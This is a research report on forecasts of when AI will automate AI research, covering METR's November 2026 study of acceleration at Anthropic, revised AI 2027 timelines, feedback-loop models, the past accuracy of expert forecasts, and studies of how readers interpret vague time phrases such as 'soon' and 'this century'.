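| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 (Lifland's median) | The model's own date, December 2028, could be too early because of unknown errors |
| December 2025 | Autonomous coding | early 2030s | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
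| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 | The same |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland's median) | New evidence from coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's study of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 | The same |

The scenario's dates in the table are from Astral Codex Ten. The December dates are from Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on a Guardian article. The report quotes Kokotajlo as writing that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and were now a little longer.

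The April 2026 update came between these forecasts and those of August, when Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had become slightly shorter. They thought the main improvement was in the model and the evidence. They also judged that AI had progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

In the August update, Lifland and colleagues also began to assume in all their forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had not previously been clear about whether they were forecasting what would happen or how fast AI could develop if only technical limits held it back. Some of them had been assuming one and some the other. A forecaster who had been allowing for government intervention could therefore publish an earlier date without becoming more optimistic about the technology.

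### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Four METR researchers took part, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes long extracts from their report.

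They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

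Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speedup of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. These included unreleased models, so outsiders who looked only at public releases had less reason to think that progress was accelerating.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. The speedup fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, possibly because Anthropic had been behind its competitors and was catching up. Naam thinks this catching up explains much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models.

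METR said that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. It also warned that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement in real work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, while other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be true if the extra money paid for experiments, data or staff, since METR ruled out only training compute.

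Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It fitted several possible curves to past results and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Because acceleration can have other causes, faster gains in benchmark scores are not enough to show that AI is speeding up research. The attribution to AI is the part of METR's conclusion that outsiders are least able to check.

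METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. Some of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence. According to Cotra, the redactions included METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration.

Critics quoted by Mother Jones question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

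METR nonetheless disagreed publicly with Anthropic on some points in a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much progress was accelerating.

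Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding, though they could still have misinterpreted the data.

### How the study moved the forecast to 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their update five days after METR's report. They estimated that, with AI, progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without it. A simple calculation gives almost the same number. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

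This surprised them because the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive one. It also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August they had judged that overall progress was behind the scenario.

The surprise would be much smaller with the 1.4 figure that includes other companies' models. Eighty percent of an acceleration of 0.4 gives a speedup of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The case for a large revision therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic's own scores or the whole industry's are the better measure.

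To turn the new evidence into dates, Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its work | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
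| Extend staff reports of their own speedup | mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

For the last row, they simulated many possible futures and discarded those in which the speedup from AI in November 2026 did not match the new estimate of 1.7. The median of the remaining futures was February 2027, three months after the post. When they also required the speedup to have been 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months is slower growth than in most of the futures that reach 1.7 in November.

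The February 2027 date deserves less weight than its precision suggests. Few of the model's simulated futures had reached 1.7 so early, and those that did tended to have fast feedback and good research taste. In the median case, AI's research taste had already matched a typical researcher's by September 2026. If the acceleration came from something the model leaves out, keeping only those futures would make the forecast too early. This filtering also doesn't account for the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which extends down to 1.3. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

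The methods in the table are also less independent than they look. They draw on METR's estimate, Anthropic's benchmark scores and reports by Anthropic's staff, so a single distortion in the company's data could affect several of them. The staff reports give the latest date, although Lifland and colleagues note that self-reports may be too optimistic. They also think the exponential trend they used for those reports may be too conservative.

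Like the group's other forecasts, Lifland's new median of 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. He gave the figure in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz. The group named the METR report as the biggest influence but not the only one, so the three-year change was not due to the report alone.

### How strong the feedback is

To double the overall rate of progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains why with a simple model in which capability grows through more training compute and better software. Suppose software normally supplies a share *s* of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, software must improve (1 + *s*)/*s* times as fast, which is 3 times if *s* is one-half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds.

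Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra combines the two using a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and gives them equal weight. Output then rises with the square root of labor, so researchers must work nine times as fast to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She therefore thinks AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as fast, though she calls this very uncertain.

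*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress.

Cotra notes that her speedup estimate of 10 is close to that of Anthropic's staff, who in informal polls in October put their own speedup from the best internal model at about 12. According to Infobae, METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

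In the August forecast, Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift was only 2. If Cotra is right that doubling progress takes roughly a tenfold speedup in research labor, then either that estimate was far too low, uplift rose extremely fast in under three months, or AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks.

Even if METR is right about the current speedup, the forecasts for 2027 depend on whether each improvement in AI adds enough research capacity to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research labor, but that each doubling also requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5/2, or 9 months, and the one after that takes less than seven, so progress keeps accelerating.

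If experiments matter as much as labor, as Cotra assumes, and the company's computing power stays fixed, doubling the labor increases research output by a factor of only 1.41. The next doubling takes 12 × 1.5/1.41, or nearly 13 months, and each later one takes longer still. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but the need for computing power turns an explosion into a gradual slowdown. In practice companies keep adding computing power, which makes a slowdown less likely, but they can't add it as quickly as they can copy an AI researcher.

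A current speedup of 1.7 is compatible with either outcome. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. That model assumes a software-only singularity, meaning that better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. It shows how fast the feedback loop could run under that assumption, but gives no evidence that the assumption is true.

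METR has more limited evidence on this question than on acceleration. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of several bottlenecks.

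Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves. Extrapolating this straightforwardly would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz agrees that acceleration is likely, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks some people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He reasons that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change the date, and past observations are too noisy to show which rate is right. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

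## Past forecasts checked against events

Nobody can yet check most forecasts of automated AI research because their dates are still in the future, but the dates of a few early ones have passed. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) mentions a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade, which did not happen. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, but this is very weak evidence of how good the forecast was, because non-arrival would also have been the more likely outcome under a forecast of 1 percent or 30 percent.

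Forecasts with nearer dates have to serve as a proxy for forecasts of when AI will be able to do AI research. They cover benchmark scores, time horizons, particular tasks and the early stages of the *AI 2027* scenario. Checking them can show whether forecasters judge the pace of AI progress well, but not whether that progress leads to automated research.

### Benchmark scores and time horizons

The LEAP experts' median forecast for 2026, a score of 14 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, soon proved too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of problems, so the result for 2026 will be at least that high.

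The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but the problem set was too small to show precisely by how much. A reader commenting on the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so the experts expected about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five. A model that solves a third of such problems on average would usually solve between three and seven in a set of 15. The commenter adds that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one.

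In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at 80 percent success, that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts'. Naam gives the same model's horizon as four hours, which would exceed all three medians. The question stays open until the end of December, and the record can only rise unless METR revises its measurements.

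The horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is METR's original trend, to get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. It would pass six hours if it kept doubling every four months, the more recent rate. The panelists also started from an outdated record, because METR had evaluated Mythos Preview in March but had not yet added the model to its published results.

A different group predicted benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes an AI Digest survey in which 421 respondents predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

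| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had better information than others, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent and the organizers updated the starting scores several weeks after the survey opened.

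RE-Bench is the benchmark closest to AI research, and a score of 1 matches its human expert baseline. AI passed that baseline in 2025, at least on the five of seven tasks that count toward the result. But experts and superforecasters in the pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had said that such a score would barely change their forecasts of acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

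The AI Digest respondents were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure in the survey was outdated, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the growth rates many of them assumed would have led to at most about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

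### Tasks from the AI Impacts surveys

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (February 2023), Levermore scored the survey's predictions for 32 narrow tasks. He looked for public evidence that an AI had done each task. Because the survey's definition of "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to build the system, he counted only forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey. By his count, the experts had expected nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were.

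He gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the task became feasible and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who gave every task a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25, and someone who gave every task a 9 in 32 chance would have scored about 0.22. The experts were therefore good at predicting how many tasks AI would be able to do, but this score is weak evidence that they knew which ones.

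Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast dates moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. Forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were also later than in 2016, while the forecast for AI researchers was earlier.

The survey method could explain some of the later dates. Grace and colleagues kept asking about tasks that AI might already have been able to do, and the curves they fit to the answers cannot assign any probability to dates before the survey. If a task was forecast for 2020 and AI did it on time, the 2023 survey would still have given it a date after 2023. Respondents may also have learned that some tasks were harder than they had seemed.

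Whether AI has achieved a task often depends on details that the short labels leave out. AI beat the best Go players long ago, but the full wording of "Beat humans at Go (after same # games)" allows the system only as many training games as those players have played. By the question's estimate, Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games and DeepMind's AlphaGo about a hundred million, so AlphaGo's victories do not count.

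Another task is to write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. AI has achieved this in any practical sense, since models that resolve four-fifths of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified can write a quicksort. But under the question's terms, the system has only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. A strict judge could still want a test with an algorithm that is new to the model, because a model trained on thousands of quicksort programs doesn't meet that condition.

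The survey's forecast date for AI being able to fine-tune a language model was 2028, and AI has very probably met the criterion early. Under that criterion, the system gets only a one-sentence instruction, but any improvement on a chosen benchmark counts. RE-Bench includes harder problems of this kind, such as fine-tuning GPT-2, although it supplies starting code and a fuller description.

The two tasks closest to AI research are harder to judge. The first, forecast for 2035, is to replicate a machine-learning paper without help, meeting the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge. The second, forecast for 2042, is to take a one-sentence research question, run a study and write an original paper good enough for a leading conference. RE-Bench doesn't show whether AI can do either task, because it tests engineering against a known score and doesn't require a convincing written argument.

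The wording for the original paper also doesn't specify a success rate. A system that writes an acceptable paper once in twenty attempts might meet the criterion years before one that does so reliably. Because a person supplies the research question, AI could also pass this test while people still direct research.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* drew interest partly because of the forecasting record of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2021 he published a scenario of the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten, whose author also worked on *AI 2027*, credits him with getting nearly all of it right. The errors it lists include two events that he expected later than they happened. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

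*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that the quantities forecast in *AI 2027* had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, although some were easy, including one passage that the authors admit was already true when they published it. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most.

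The 65 percent figure depends on how the group combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Averaging all 15 gives 75 percent, but the group averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate. The individual results varied widely:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
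- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, well below the predicted 85 percent.
- Time horizons at 80 percent success grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace in a graph that it had published with an error.

AI's contribution to research was also behind the *AI 2027* scenario, mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting point. After the group wrote the scenario, METR published an experiment in which software developers took longer when they could use AI tools. The group then decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

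The November 2026 evidence overturned this grade. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. A rough calculation supports their judgment. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, Cotra's simple model implies that software is improving 2 to 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI, which is ahead of the scenario. But if the overall speedup is only 1.3, as benchmark scores from the whole industry suggest, the model gives about 1.5 to 1.6, which is still behind.

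The grades for 2025 still stand, since progress that year was slower than predicted. But the new evidence weakens the forecast that the group based on them, because the group could not have told from one year's average pace that progress was about to speed up. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

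### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim that experts have always said human-level AI was about twenty years away, a common reason for dismissing all such forecasts. Their database held 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each of these 95 to one median date, most commonly 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They found no support for a related joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

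Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the pair mistook a column recording how each prediction was made for one recording who was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

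Armstrong then compared the groups again, using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters:

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The saying therefore matches the most common answer, but only about a third of the predictions fall between 10 and 25 years ahead, even though this range is wider than the original one. The groups also differ considerably, although the percentages are rough because there are so few predictions. When Armstrong and Sotala published their study in 2012, twenty-year forecasts made after 1992 had not yet come due, so the database could not show that they were wrong.

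People who publish a date may also expect AI sooner than their colleagues do. Müller and Bostrom recount in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) that the AI researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s on when computers would show "intelligence at adult human level". Most seem to have expected it to take more than forty years. Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count the poll as a single prediction.

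Surveys since 2011 are a better test, because they include people who would not have volunteered a date. Müller and Bostrom report that the median answer in a 2011 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom was 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a date of 2060 from its 2019 survey. The definitions and respondents differ, so small changes in the table mean little.

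| Survey | 50% date for human-level AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Forecasts made between 2011 and 2022 consistently put human-level AI about forty years away. Skeptics were right that the predicted date kept receding, although the wait was about forty years and not the twenty they claimed. Since then, the predicted wait has fallen by more than half in under three years. It is now close to twenty years, but only because the predicted date has moved earlier.

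### Why a miss does not supply a correction

Experts have underestimated several benchmarks, but there is no obvious way to work out how far to move their long-range dates earlier as a result. LEAP's experts expected a score of 33 percent on the coding benchmark about five years after their survey. Suppose a model reached that score in three months. The panel's date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, if it arrives this century. Subtracting the difference from that date gives 2045, but shortening the whole wait in the same proportion, to a twentieth, gives 2027.

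When benchmark scores start low, forecasts are also more likely to be too low than too high, because a forecast of 14 percent can be at most 14 percentage points too high but up to 86 points too low. Several misses are not independent evidence if they have the same cause. The arrival of reasoning models raised scores on many benchmarks at once, so forecasters who failed to anticipate them would have been wrong about all of those benchmarks.

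Forecasters also disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that advanced AI is decades away. They differ mainly in how closely they think benchmark scores track progress toward AI that can do everything people do. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. Even a group that predicted every score correctly could be wrong about when HLMI will arrive.

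Levermore tested whether lengthening or shortening all the predicted times to milestones in the 2016 survey by the same factor would have made the forecasts more accurate. Multiplying the times by 1.5 worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. These were short-range forecasts, and he scored them in early 2023, so the best correction today could be different.

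Whether forecasts were too early or too late also depends on who made them. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several public predictions that overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. One person gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of the year an AI would prove theorems as competently as he could. Moving everyone's dates earlier would have made these forecasts less accurate.

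Given these misses, anyone who chose a late date because they expected benchmark scores to rise slowly still has good reason to choose an earlier one. Someone who expected the scores to rise quickly, but doubts that they measure the ability to do research, has learned much less from the misses.

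## How readers interpret vague time phrases

Many readers never see a forecaster's dates and probabilities. They read only that AI will be able to do AI research "soon" or "in the coming decades", and have to work out how long that is. No published experiment appears to have measured how long readers take such phrases to mean in forecasts about AI. The nearest study, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, gave readers dates instead. The evidence on vague phrases comes from linguistics, psychology and research on earthquake and volcano warnings, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

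People who follow AI closely also have trouble with these phrases. In the online discussion *What are the numbers in mind for the super short AGI*, someone asks whether "short" timelines mean two to three years, five to ten, or ten to twenty. A December 2024 post, *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines?*, defines "very short" as five years or less, which a reader could not guess from the phrase alone.

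### From "the future" to "this century"

"The future" is the broadest of these phrases. In an online survey for *Cognitive representations of the future*, Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006) asked 572 people in 24 countries what point in time the word brings to mind. The median answer was 10 years ahead and the mean was 15. Respondents' ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years.

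A more recent study found a shorter period. Milfont, Cuttance-Dunne and Ellis, in *Does episodic future thinking differ when considering the future*, asked 212 American adults in 2024 how far ahead they think on a typical day. They randomly assigned people to consider the future in general, or the future of either the natural environment or the work environment. The most common answer was between one and five years. The question may have encouraged short answers, because it listed "days, weeks, months or years" as possible units but not decades. Milfont and colleagues also asked about daily habits of thought, whereas Tonn and colleagues asked about a word.

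Both results suggest that forecasts of automated research often concern a period people seldom think about. The latest AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence, 2042, is 16 years away, which is about how far ahead Tonn and colleagues' respondents could picture the future. Milfont and colleagues also cite a 2017 Institute for the Future survey of more than 2,800 Americans, in which 53 percent rarely thought more than 30 years ahead.

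"Long-term" can mean much less than 30 years. According to the Oxford Martin School's *How long is long term?*, people who discuss policy rarely define the phrase, and they often mean the period up to 2030 or 2050, or sometimes anything after the next election. When people tie the phrase to a fixed year, it covers less time as that year approaches. The year 2030 is now closer than the point most people think of as "the future", and several forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then.

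There seem to be no measurements of how readers understand "in the coming decades" or "this century", so only their literal meanings are available as a guide. "This century" has a definite end but covers more than seventy years. "Probably this century" would be a fair summary of the LEAP experts' forecast for AGI, but a reader who pictures the 2090s would not expect that forecast to imply a chance of about 40 percent by 2050. "In the coming decades" also fails to distinguish between forecasts, since it fits both 2042 and 2080.

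### The usual timescale of the subject

How long a time people take "soon" to mean depends on the event it describes. In *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985) ran two experiments in which people read sentences about everyday acts, containing words such as "soon", "recent" and "just", and estimated the length of time in numbers. The acts differed in how often people do them and how long they take. People gave longer estimates for rare acts and for lengthy ones. For example, "just" covers a longer time when someone has just married than when someone has just smoked a cigarette.

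*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a mathematical model. It uses ratings from an online survey of native English speakers, who judged statements such as "Tom had his birthday recently", given that the birthday was one day ago. The survey covered six events, four phrases and seven lengths of time for each event. A hundred people rated each combination, giving 16,800 ratings.

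The model has one part for the event and one for the phrase. Each event has a characteristic timescale, σ<sub>e</sub>. If the event happened *t* ago, the first part converts that time into a number *x* between 0.5 (it has only just happened) and 1 (it is long past):

x = Φ(t/σ<sub>e</sub>)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that belongs to the bell curve. The second part gives how well the phrase fits, from 0 to 1:

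exp(−½((x − μ<sub>a</sub>)/σ<sub>a</sub>)²)

Here μ<sub>a</sub> is the value of *x* at which the phrase fits best, and σ<sub>a</sub> is how far it stretches to either side. Both values are the same for every event. For "recently" they are 0.45 and 0.09, and for "some time ago" they are 0.78 and 0.19. The table follows from these values and the published timescales of the events.

| Event | Time after which "recently" scores below 0.5 | Time at which "some time ago" fits best |
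|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Birthday | 1 month | 5.5 months |
| Vacation | 1.3 months | 7 months |
| Sabbatical | 2.6 months | 14 months |
| Year abroad | 4 months | 22 months |
| Marriage | 7.5 months | 3.4 years |

"Recently" therefore covers a period about 2,500 times as long for a marriage as for brushing teeth. The phrases also overlap. "Some time ago" fits a marriage best at 3.4 years, but the model still gives "a long time ago" a score of 0.63 at that point. The proportions in the table are neat partly because the model assumes that changing the event stretches every phrase by the same factor. But Kenneweg and colleagues found that it predicted the ratings about as well as a model with a separate curve for each combination of phrase and event, which needs many more parameters.

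Both studies asked about familiar events, and the model covers only phrases about the past. Automated AI research has never happened, so it has no usual frequency or duration, and readers have to base their timescale on something else. "Soon" might mean next year to someone who thinks of AI as a series of product releases, and a generation to someone who thinks of it as another industrial revolution.

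The experiment by Milfont and colleagues is some evidence that a broad subject can have this effect. People asked to think about the natural environment were more likely than the others to give an answer of more than ten years, and seven of the 69 chose more than 30 years, compared with one in each of the other two groups. People asked to think about work gave much the same answers as those asked about the future in general, although some of them mentioned automation. Readers may therefore assume a shorter period when an article presents AI as an issue of jobs rather than of humanity's future, but nobody has compared the two.

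It is harder to say how much longer the periods became. The team had ChatGPT and Gemini calculate averages from the answers people typed in. For the natural environment, ChatGPT gave an average of 30.3 years and Gemini gave 9.5. For the future in general, they gave 9.2 and 5.5 years. At least one of them must have miscalculated, so the averages support the direction of the effect but not its size.

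### What the reader already expects

Readers may also interpret a vague phrase as the date they already had in mind, and those dates vary widely. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 American survey in which the median guess, excluding people who said "never", was two years until AGI and five years until human-level AI. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that most respondents in a Swedish survey did not expect AGI ever to arrive, and only 12 percent expected it within ten years.

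A reader who expects human-level AI within five years has no reason to look for a longer meaning in a claim that AI will automate research "in the coming years". Someone who thinks human-level AI will never arrive may treat the phrase as hype or assume that it means several decades. These surveys show how much expectations differ, but they did not test whether the differences change how people read a phrase.

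A stated date may not override what readers already think. In a study that UC Merced describes, people who read that human-level AI could arrive within a few years changed their expectations only slightly. A vague phrase probably has even less influence, since readers can accept it without changing their minds.

### Who is speaking

Listeners can quickly learn what a particular person means by a vague phrase. Cao and Schuster, in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, first measured ordinary usage. They showed British participants a man in an airport queue beside a sign with the expected wait, and asked them to divide 100 points among the things he might say on the phone. "For a bit" scored highest at 15 minutes, averaging 56 points, and fell to 8 at 45 minutes. "For a while" peaked at an hour, and the two phrases were about equally likely at 30 minutes.

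The team then used the 30-minute wait to test whether people adapt to a speaker's habits. Thirty new participants heard the man say five times that he would be there "for a bit" when the sign showed 30 minutes. Another thirty heard him say "for a while" at the same point. Afterwards, each group expected him to keep using the phrase they had heard, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, the waits were longer on average in the first group, and Cao and Schuster could not rule out that people were responding to this rather than to his habits.

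Participants in the experiment saw the true length of the wait every time, but readers of AI forecasts don't get that feedback. If a company's chief executive says that automated research will arrive "soon", it may be years before anyone can compare the word with the event. Some readers will have seen the same person give a date elsewhere and can use it to interpret "soon". Newcomers have only the word, so the public may learn very little from a phrase that is reasonably clear to specialists.

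The range of times a phrase covers also depends on the situation, even when the speaker is equally unfamiliar. In a second version, a woman who felt unwell was going to lie down, and her phone showed a timer. "For a bit" got between 35 and 48 points at every length from 5 to 60 minutes, without the sharp drop seen in the queue version.

### A limit or a best guess

"Within ten years" literally means at any time from now until ten years from now, but people tend to picture the end of that period. *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, by Doyle, McClure and colleagues, reports earlier research finding that people given a forecast for a ten-year period thought an eruption was less likely today than in year 10. Doyle, McClure and colleagues found the same tendency with periods of less than a week. *A tale of two cities* (McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai,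 2015) found it with earthquakes and aftershocks.

A US Geological Survey report describes an extreme case, in which a person heard that there was a 50 percent chance of a damaging aftershock "in the next three weeks" and concluded that those three weeks would be safe. The person mistook the period of danger for the wait before the danger began.

For long periods, "within the next" produced less of this bias than "in the next", but Doyle and colleagues found no such benefit for periods under a week. Scientists interpreted the short periods no better than other people did.

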